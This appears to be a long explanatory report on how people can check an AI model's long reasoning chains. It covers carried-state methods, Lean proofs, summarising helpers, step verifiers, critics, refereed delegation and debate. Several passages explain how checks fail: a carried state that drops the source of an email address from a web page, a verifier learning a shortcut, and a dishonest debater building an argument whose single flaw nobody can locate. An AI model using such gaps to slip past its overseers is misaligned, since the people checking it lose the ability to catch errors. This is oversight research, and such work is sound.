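A version that carried a smaller state of 2,000 tokens did slightly worse than the main one, while a version that carried 1,000 did clearly worse but still improved with training. The researchers lacked the resources to train larger models, but they ran two without further training, the larger with 120 billion parameters. Both kept nearly all of their usual performance when *C* was 16,000.

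The model wrote each stretch with only the question and the carried text as input, so a checker who reads both has everything the model had, apart from what it learned in training. If she has only a list of premises, she can't be sure of that.

Suppose a stretch of the tank problem opens with this state: "The tank holds 600 litres at 9:00. The net loss is 15 litres a minute. Still to find: when a worker should arrive, ten minutes before the tank is empty." The model works out that 600 / 15 = 40, so the tank is empty at 9:40 and the worker should arrive at 9:30. The checker can confirm both times from the opening state, then confirm that the closing state gives 9:30. These checks show that if the opening state is right, the closing state is too. If other checkers do the same for every other stretch, the final answer is right, because the first stretch opens with only the question.

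The saving is large for long chains. Aghajohari and colleagues also trained a version with 23 stretches and a limit of 96,000 tokens. If 23 people each checked one stretch and read everything before it, they would read about 1.2 million tokens in total. If they worked from the carried states instead, they would read about 184,000, just under twice the length of the chain. The researchers estimate that 8,000 tokens is about 20 textbook pages, so each person would read about 20 pages, while the last stretch with its full history would be about 240.

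If the state is wrong, the checker of a later stretch won't notice. Suppose the state wrongly gives the net loss as 25 litres a minute. The model then concludes that the tank is empty at 9:24 and the worker should arrive at 9:14, and the checker passes the stretch. Only the person who checked the stretch where the 25 first appeared could have caught the error. The model may also be less likely to correct itself, because it can no longer reread the working behind the number, although it still has the question and could redo the calculation.

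Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose an agent working on the tank problem looked up the hose's timer in an early stretch and found that the hose shuts off at 9:20. The tank then holds 300 litres at 9:20, loses 20 litres a minute after that, and is empty at 9:35. If the state omits the timer, the model and the checker will both arrive at 9:40, and nothing in the state will reveal the error. To prevent this, the person checking the stretch where the timer was dropped would have had to ask what later stretches would need, as well as whether the text was true.

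Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a task where omissions would hurt, because a solver has to keep track of every word already filled in. On 7 × 7 grids, the two larger models did about as well with Delethink as with their full history, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse with Delethink. These models had not been trained to choose what to carry over, so a trained model might do better. The researchers also say the approach could never work for tasks that depend on finding facts scattered through a long text.

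Outcome training should discourage omissions that lead to wrong answers, but it gives the model no reason to keep information that only the overseer needs. A carried state might read "Next: email the client list to this address" without mentioning that the address came from a web page. The email goes out either way, so training doesn't penalize the omission. A checker who judges from the opening state will probably approve the email. The developer should therefore save the text that Delethink removes from the model's view, so that someone can trace a suspicious item back to its source.

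In InftyThink, an earlier method, the model instead periodically summarises its reasoning and continues from the summary. Aghajohari and colleagues objected that InftyThink's training examples tied the model to one hand-designed pattern. InftyThink's successor, *InftyThink+* (2026), uses reinforcement learning. A summary can be much easier to read than 4,000 tokens of raw working, but the checker has to verify the summary too. Whether the model or a separate helper writes it, a summary can omit or misreport parts of the reasoning, whereas the verbatim excerpt that Delethink carries forward may be incomplete but can't misreport the text it came from.

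### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a program can do nearly all of the step-by-step checking. Lean is a programming language in which an author formally states a theorem and its proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated hypotheses, earlier results and the basic axioms. A reader then needs to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof, even if it would fill hundreds of pages. The reader should also check for added axioms and for Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an unproved claim stand, but a program can search for both.

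Lean would accept a proof that if 600 − 15*t* = 0, then *t* = 40, and also a proof that if 600 − 25*t* = 0, then *t* = 24. Both theorems are true, but neither refers to a hose, so someone still has to decide which equation describes the tank.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, so people had to read the arguments for the rest.

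OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and that the other two relied on the same construction, so in effect they had inherited the error. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

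The unverified manuscripts leave experts with a lot to read. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

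A Lean proof establishes that the theorem follows as formally stated, but not that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example, in which the theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. ChatGPT found the right factors, (*x* − 1)² and (*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, although the written argument was still wrong.

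They found similar mismatches in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. In one of the paper's lemmas, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of a function is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of a certain solution that comes from it. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, which is a weaker claim, and its proof is somewhat different. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its method.

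Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who uses the lemma with *m* + 4 in her own work is relying on a claim that the Lean code doesn't establish. Similarly, if an overseer reads a model's reasoning to learn how it reached a conclusion, a formal proof of the same conclusion by another route doesn't help her.

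A program can't easily close this gap by translating the paper more carefully. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a translator could still do well on most real papers, but no method can guarantee a faithful translation every time.

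People also have to work out what they can learn from a verified proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

Outside mathematics, the hypotheses are often the part of a proof most likely to be wrong. An engineer could formally prove that deleting a storage volume is safe if the backups are on a different volume. Lean would accept the proof without checking where the backups actually are. In the PocketOS case, by Crane's account, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so the company would have lost its data despite the proof.

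### How the methods compare

| Method | What a checker reads | Effect on what the model can do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained subtasks | One subtask with its input and output | Better than a simple program at reading trial reports; likely to be worse where the pieces interact | Tasks that someone knows how to split |
| Named premises | A step and its premises | Extra writing at every step; any loss of ability is unclear | Deductions, and less reliably arguments from evidence and decisions about actions |
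| Carried state | The question, the opening state and one stretch | Little or no loss in competition mathematics; worse on large crosswords | Tasks whose important results fit in the state |
| Formal proof | The theorem and its definitions | Extra work after the solution, and more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof | Mathematics and other claims that people can state exactly |

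Formal proof saves the most reading, but few of an agent's decisions can be stated exactly enough for it. Carried state covers more kinds of work, and it has the best evidence of reducing ability only slightly, although that evidence comes mainly from problems with a single checkable answer. Its record in mathematics is weak reassurance for tasks where a forgotten detail can make an action dangerous, such as deleting a backup.

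The methods also differ in what they assure the checker. With self-contained subtasks and carried states, the model is given no more of the task than the checker is, so it can't have relied on an earlier remark that she hasn't read. Named premises and formal proofs reduce only what the checker has to read, so the model may still have reached its conclusion for other reasons.

A developer could combine them by requiring the model to record a source for each item in its carried state. The state in the email example would then read "address: from a web page, opened in stretch 3", which would give the checker a reason to question the address. A program could confirm that the address appears on a page the agent opened in that stretch, which is easier than judging whether the agent should send the email. The program would catch a false source, but it wouldn't detect that the model had left an important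 item out of the state.

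## Training helpers to supply context, verify steps and criticise

When a model leaves an item out of its carried state, the item is still in the full log, but few people have time to read it all. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors once tasks are at the limit of what experts can do. A developer can train a helper to read the log for them.

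The helper can give the overseer a briefing on what the earlier steps established, so that she can judge the next step herself. It can instead return a score for how likely the step is to be correct, or a critique that explains what is wrong with it. In each case the helper has read the chain and the overseer hasn't, so it matters how much she must read to check whether the helper is right.

### Briefings made from summaries

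In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted people to train a model to summarise whole books, but a person can't judge a summary of a novel without reading the novel. They estimated that collecting training data from people who had read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their own method.

Their program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries at a time, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. This usually took four rounds. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the program also gave the model its own summaries of earlier passages, or as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once.

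People trained the model on one summary at a time. They wrote some examples, then chose the better summary from each pair the model wrote. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised. After the first round, that text was itself a set of summaries.

The same method could be used to brief an overseer on step 700 of a chain. At about 30 tokens per step, the 699 earlier steps total about 21,000 tokens.

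1. A program cuts the 699 steps into 35 blocks of about 20 steps each.
2. The helper summarises the blocks in order, in about 100 tokens each, with its earlier summaries in view.
3. It merges the 35 summaries into three, of about 200 tokens each.
4. The overseer reads those three summaries and step 700.

She reads about 600 tokens of background instead of 21,000. To train the helper, people would compare two summaries of the same block. They would need to read only that block and the summaries before it.

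Because nobody reads the whole chain, an early omission can spread. Suppose block 2 proves a bound for every *n* of at least 5, and the helper summarises this as "proves the bound". Whoever judges that summary may notice the missing condition, or may accept the omission because the summary has to be short. The helper then reads "proves the bound" as background to the next 33 blocks. The merged summary also lacks the condition, because it is built from summaries that omit it, and the people who judge it see the same incomplete text. The overseer then approves step 700, which applies the bound to *n* = 3, a case the proof doesn't cover.

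If each round of summarising keeps a given detail 90% of the time, two rounds keep it 81% of the time. The briefing for a step that depends on five such details would then be complete only about 35% of the time, assuming the losses are independent.

Wu and colleagues saw errors build up in this way. They had people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of each from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but the model's average score was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage.

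The model made some mistakes because it had too little context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Other details become important only later, such as a clue in a mystery novel or the condition on *n*, which looks minor until step 700 violates it.

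The researchers considered letting people consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but decided against it, partly because their models could read so little at once. Current models can read far more, so a helper could start from step 700 and search all 35 blocks for anything that bears on it. It would then recognise that a condition on *n* matters. But it must search the blocks again for every step the overseer asks about, whereas it can write general summaries once and reuse them.

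The book project also let a reader trace a fact in a summary back to its original passage, which would help an overseer find false statements but not omissions. People were also instructed to mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". If a briefing used the same convention, as in "proves the bound [for all *n*?]", the overseer would know what to look up.

Developers already use models to report on long runs. In the system that *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes, one AI agent chooses a research question, carries out the study and writes the paper. A second agent re-runs the study from its records, checks that plans came before results, and returns a verdict with numbered findings. After the run, a third reads the paper and the records, then writes an assessment. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses automated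 reading of agents' transcripts to look for problems such as tool failures and guessing. To learn whether a briefing improves oversight, researchers would have to give some reviewers the briefing and others the log, then compare how many planted faults each group finds.

### Step verifiers trained on people's labels

A step verifier returns a number, which *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) writes as *p*(*E*ₜ | *Q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ). Here *E*ₜ indicates whether step *t* contains an error, *Q* is the question and *s*₁ … *s*ₜ are the steps so far. Judging a step therefore still requires reading the question and every step so far, but a machine does this reading instead of a person.

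*Let's Verify Step by Step* shows how people produce the labels for such a model. OpenAI's researchers gave labellers a maths problem, its correct final answer and a model's solution divided into steps. The researchers withheld any reference solution to avoid favouring one route to the answer. Labellers marked a correct, reasonable step positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't, and they marked any other step negative. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step.

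The training set had about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the current verifier, so each of these contained a mistake that the verifier had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient for training. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so some labels may be wrong.

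The verifier learned to predict the label at the end of each step, and the researchers multiplied the probabilities for all steps to score a solution. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

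Multiplying the step scores suits short solutions, but for long chains the product would mostly measure length. If a verifier gave every step of a flawless 1,000-step chain a score of 0.99, the chain would score 0.00004. Using the lowest step score, which the researchers also tried, avoids this problem.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also argues that rewarding each correct step is safer, because the model learns to reason in ways that people endorse and its reasoning is more likely to stay readable. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers used the verifier's scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

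Stopping at the first error reduced the labelling work, but it left the verifier with no labelled steps after a mistake to train on. Datasets that label those steps follow different rules. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a convention that marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect. In *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for biological protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make later steps wrong. An overseer who gets a low score for a step after a mistake needs to know which convention produced the score.

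Formal checking still leaves open what an error label should mean. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into Lean and marks the first one that isn't justified. ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first error, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's gap on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this directly. The translation can also fail. In one example, the mathematics was sound, but the step got an error label because the Lean code used a form of a theorem's name that the installed library didn't accept.

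### Labels from sampled continuations

Labelling steps by hand is slow, so many developers instead have a model continue from each step several times and score the step by the share of continuations that reach the known answer.

One example is the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100, whose answer is 5,050. A solution starts by pairing the numbers from the outside in, and may then continue in two ways. The counts below are invented for illustration, with ten continuations from each point.

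| Prefix | Continuations that reach 5,050 | Score | Is the latest step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 = 101, and so on." | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The same, then "There are 100 such pairs." | 6 | 0.6 | No, there are 50 |
| The same, then "Adding the pairs one at a time gives 101, 202, 303…" | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |

The false step scores 0.6 because the model often goes on to correct the wrong count. The valid step scores 0.2 because it leads to a long addition in which the model usually makes a mistake. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore labels the false step "correct" and the valid step "incorrect".

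Some developers compare each step's score with the one before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) accepts a step if its score is high enough relative to the score of the preceding prefix. It uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for the first step, or if the preceding prefix scored zero. In the example, the false step's score is 67% of the preceding score, and the valid step's is 22%. Any relative cut-off low enough to accept the valid step would also accept the false one.

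The score therefore measures how likely one particular solver is to succeed from the prefix. This is useful for choosing which unfinished solution to continue, but it is a poor guide for an overseer checking whether the latest step is true.

The estimates are also noisy. If the real chance of success after the false step is 60%, ten continuations will produce four or fewer successes about one time in six, and the label will flip. Taking more samples reduces the noise but requires more computation, and long chains already need a lot. Ten continuations from every step of a 1,000-step chain would mean generating about 5 million further steps, because the average continuation would be about 500 steps long.

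### Verifiers that need fewer labels, or none

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) replaced both the labellers and the known answers with repeated checking. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems. A larger model then checked each solution 16 separate times, judging every step. The researchers took the majority verdict on each step and, for each solution, kept one check that matched the majority on every step. They used about 63,000 of these checks to train a verifier.

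This verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. A verifier trained on single checks scored 63.9, and one trained on checks by a model that had seen the right answer scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biased that model's checks, so it tended to pass flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and to reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong. The labellers in OpenAI's project also saw the final answer, so they may have been biased in the same way.

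The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the automatic labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched on 76%. If each check were right 76% of the time and the checks' mistakes were unrelated, the majority verdict of 16 checks would be right nearly 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the checking model repeatedly misjudged certain steps, although some of the disagreements may come from the researchers' own labelling errors.

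When Rahman and colleagues used their verifiers' verdicts as training rewards, the version that explained its verdicts worked best, even though it had been slightly worse at judging steps on ProcessBench than the version that gave only verdicts. The model they trained with the explaining verifier's rewards averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers.

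In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) present TIPS, a method that trains a model to check steps using known answers but no step labels. The model reads a problem and a complete solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Nobody scores its step labels, but checking the steps is a good way to predict the outcome, so training should favour careful checking.

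TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 training solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at locating the first error in faulty solutions and its accuracy at recognising correct ones. The table compares TIPS with verifiers trained in other ways.

| Judge | Source of training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter verifier | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
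| 4-billion-parameter verifier, an earlier method with 197,000 solutions | Outcomes | 41.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier | OpenAI's human step labels | 56.5 |
| 14-billion-parameter verifier (Rahman and colleagues) | Majority of 16 model checks | 67.5 |
| 72-billion-parameter verifier | Sampled continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| 4-billion-parameter verifier (Fan and colleagues) | Outcomes | 85.2 |
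| o1-mini | No training as a verifier | 87.9 |

The base models differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Fan and colleagues' test of a sibling model gives a fairer comparison. Training added 13.9 points when the model reasoned in writing before giving its labels, and 0.7 points when it had to give them straight away. Writing out the checks seems to let feedback on outcomes improve judgements of steps.

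Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, which is a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the true step labels:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

*Z* is the written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome, and *R* what the model has taken in before it starts to reason. The left side is the information *Z* gives about *Y*. The first term on the right is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to an error rate of *P*ₑ, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

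If the two outcomes are equally likely at first, the first term is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate, the second is about 0.47 bits, and if the step labels determine the outcome, the third is zero. The reasoning must then carry at least 0.53 bits about the step labels. But that information might only be that some step is wrong. Identifying which of eight equally likely steps is wrong takes 3 bits, so the bound doesn't show that the verifier can find the error. The evidence that it can is the ProcessBench score.

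In one experiment, an older 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at predicting outcomes as training continued, while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A developer who measured only the outcome predictions would have thought the verifier was still improving.

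The gains were also smaller for agents. The same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% on AgentProcessBench, which uses agents' logs. In mathematics, a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step. An agent can also fail because it never took a necessary action or stopped looking for evidence too soon, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

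TIPS reads the finished solution, so it suits reviews after the fact better than decisions about the next action. It also needs training examples with known outcomes, which are hard to get for long-term forecasts or for actions too dangerous to try.

### Judging a run of actions as a whole

Even a perfect step verifier can miss harm that no single step causes, such as the 15 small increases in inflow that keep the tank from ever emptying. If a verifier gives each increase a 0.99 chance of being harmless, multiplying those chances still gives the whole series a 0.86 chance of being harmless.

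OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from July 2026, describes judging sequences of actions as well as single ones. To do this, a helper needs a verdict on the whole run that isn't just a combination of its verdicts on the steps. *BioPRM* has a separate output for the whole protocol, which doesn't have to equal a combination of the step scores. In the records for its main experiments, however, a protocol is labelled correct exactly when all of its steps are, so a model can't learn from those labels to recognise harmless steps that add up to a harmful result.

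A developer could create such examples in pairs. One log might contain 10 of the small increases and the other 15, with everything else unchanged. The individual actions look the same in both logs, so a model can learn to tell them apart only by tracking the total.

### Critics that help people find flaws

A critic describes a flaw, which the overseer can check for herself. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written of model-generated summaries. Each summary covered a single aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The researchers also trained the critic to predict whether a person would find a given critique helpful, and used those predictions to rank its critiques.

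They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Missing content accounted for the largest part of the increase, which is encouraging for briefings because leaving something out is the most dangerous fault they can have.

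To test whether people simply accepted whatever the model wrote, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw in a summary and later check whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half even with the model's help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of the others', so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

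McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to make sure that the current critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict those ratings and used its predictions to reward the critic.

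A person who rates critiques of ordinary code may not know whether the critic has missed something serious. If she planted a bug in the code, she knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. Long chains of reasoning raise the same problem, and she could plant errors there too, by changing step 40 so that step 700 no longer follows and rewarding the critic for finding the connection. McAleese and colleagues note that planted bugs are harder for people to spot than natural ones and more severe on average.

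CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example without help. On code with natural errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there, and longer critiques contained more of these. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They contributed mainly by removing bad comments, since they often deleted comments but less often added new ones.

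Both experiments used models that are several generations old, and reviewers could read the whole text they were judging. A person who reviews a chain of 1,000 steps can't reject a false critique as easily, because the evidence against it may be anywhere in the chain.

More recently, Rahman and colleagues tried criticism without human reviewers. A model checked solutions, criticised its own checks and then revised them. Verifiers trained on the revised checks did better than those trained on single checks, but voting on each step worked best. Criticism can therefore improve a model's verdicts, but the test didn't measure how much a current critic would help a person.

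Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise some poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, and this gap was not clearly smaller in larger models. An overseer therefore shouldn't ignore a low score just because the critic can't explain it.

### Critiques that cite earlier steps

Suppose a verifier gives step 700 of an agent's log a score of 0.1. The overseer can't tell from this score what the problem is, and may have to read the previous 699 steps to find out. A critic might instead write: "Step 700 opens the file at the address from step 212, but step 388 moved the file." The overseer can check this by reading those three steps.

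If a verifier flags 50 steps in a chain of 1,000, an overseer who wants to confirm the flags may have to read the entire chain. If each flag comes with a critique that cites two earlier steps, she only has to read the flagged and cited steps, at most 150 in total. False alarms also take less time to dismiss. For example, if a critique claims that step 388 moved a particular file, she can reject it as soon as she sees that the step moved a different one.

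CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of the code it reviewed. A critic for long chains of reasoning could quote earlier steps in the same way, and a program could check that the quotations are exact. Developers could also reward the critic for citing only as much as the reader needs.

A critique of an agent's log, like a list of premises, can omit relevant steps, such as a later step 540 that undid the problem by moving the file back. The overseer can ask the critic to look for such steps, but a critic rewarded for finding flaws has little incentive to look hard. Debate addresses this by assigning a second helper to answer the critic.

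When a step is wrong, a good critique can save the overseer from reading the whole chain. When the critic finds nothing, the overseer can't confirm that the chain is sound by reading a few steps, so she has to rely on the critic's record. Developers can measure that record by planting faults and counting how many the critic misses.

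## Opposed helpers and the search for the faulty step

An overseer who can't tell whether a critic has missed something can give the same chain to a second AI and reward it for proving the critic wrong. If the two disagree about the result, she can trace their disagreement to a step they dispute and judge that step without reading the rest.

### Refereed delegation

Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea, for a client who pays for powerful servers to run a program too slow for her own machine. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method called refereed delegation, in which several servers run the same program. The client is guaranteed to be able to determine the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

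Suppose two servers run the same 1,024-step program on the same data and report different answers. The state after a step is everything in the machine's memory at that point. The client, or a referee acting for her, then does the following:

1. She has each server commit to its state after every step. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a later version of the method, each party turns every state into a short fingerprint and combines these into a single fingerprint of the whole run. Changing any state would change that fingerprint, so neither party can alter its account later.
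2. She compares the two records for steps 1 to 512. If they match, the first difference lies in steps 513 to 1,024. Otherwise it lies in steps 1 to 512.
3. She repeats this with the half that contains the first difference, until one step is left.
4. She carries out that step herself, starting from the state on which both servers agree, and sees which server reported the wrong result.

If the servers' reported states first differ after step 612, round 1 leaves steps 513 to 1,024, round 2 leaves 513 to 768, round 3 leaves 513 to 640 and round 4 leaves 577 to 640. Six more rounds leave only step 612. The referee never reads the 611 steps before it. She can trust the state after step 611 because both servers reported it and one of them is honest. A run of a million steps would take 20 rounds.

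The method works in practice. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs that ran on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a company now uses one of these protocols to give competing servers a reason to be truthful.

The search for the faulty step requires fixed rules, complete states and at least one honest party. In *Dave* (2024), another protocol of this kind, fixed rules mean that the parties must agree on the starting state and on the function that turns each state into the next, and that the referee must be able to verify one use of that function.

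Ordinary-language reasoning has no such function. One model may begin the tank problem with the net rate and another with the volume, and both may be right, so the first difference between their chains isn't necessarily an error. The two AIs therefore have to argue about a single chain, and a judge has to decide whether the disputed step is correct.

A chain of thought also lacks complete states of a manageable size. A program's memory contains everything that can affect its next step, but in a chain of thought, the complete state is normally the entire prefix. A carried state is shorter, but it may leave out something that matters.

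Refereed delegation assumes that at least one party is honest but does nothing to ensure it. A client can make this more likely by hiring servers from rival companies. But two copies of one model may make the same mistake, and without a disagreement the search for the faulty step never starts.

Even an honest AI may be less able to find the faulty step than an honest server. The server has run the program, so it knows the correct state after every step. An AI may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong.

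### Debate in ordinary language

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One AI submits the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function line by line. The second disputes one line, which calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

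Each reply narrows the dispute, as each round of halving does. Debaters can also halve a written chain directly. If the chain has 1,024 steps, they split the claim that all of them are correct into one claim about the first 512 steps and another about the last 512. After ten splits, the judge assesses a claim about one step.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate mainly as a way to train AIs. The judge's verdict sets the reward, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, an AI trained to win should learn to give true answers. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could settle problems far too hard for her to solve alone. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a flaw if there is one.

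### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arises under these conditions:

1. The argument fails because of a small number of faulty steps, perhaps only one.
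2. It is so long that random checks are unlikely to find them.
3. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are faulty. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
4. Some correct arguments are just as long and would also collapse if a few steps were wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same thing about them.
5. The honest debater can't convince the judge that a flaw in the correct argument, if it had one, would have come to light.

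The judge then hears much the same exchange whether or not the argument is sound. She can tell the difference only by checking a large share of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 steps is false and nobody knows which. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be correct, yet the argument is certainly wrong. Each time the debaters halve the chain, the honest one has to guess which half contains the flaw, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If every debate ends with the judge checking one step, it would take roughly 3,100 debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the flaw, which is more work than checking every step once.

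A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will be. Suppose it must defend the false claim that a bridge will hold. It picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the north pier carries less than 40 tonnes". It then argues for that statement and for "if the north pier carries less than 40 tonnes, the bridge will hold".

If the pier carries less than 40 tonnes, the "if" claim is false. If it doesn't, the statement about the pier is false, and the "if" claim counts as true in formal logic because its condition is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and an opponent who doesn't know the load can't say which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim again so that exactly one of the resulting four is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

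They also give an example with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably pick the false one could also factor the number, which is infeasible.

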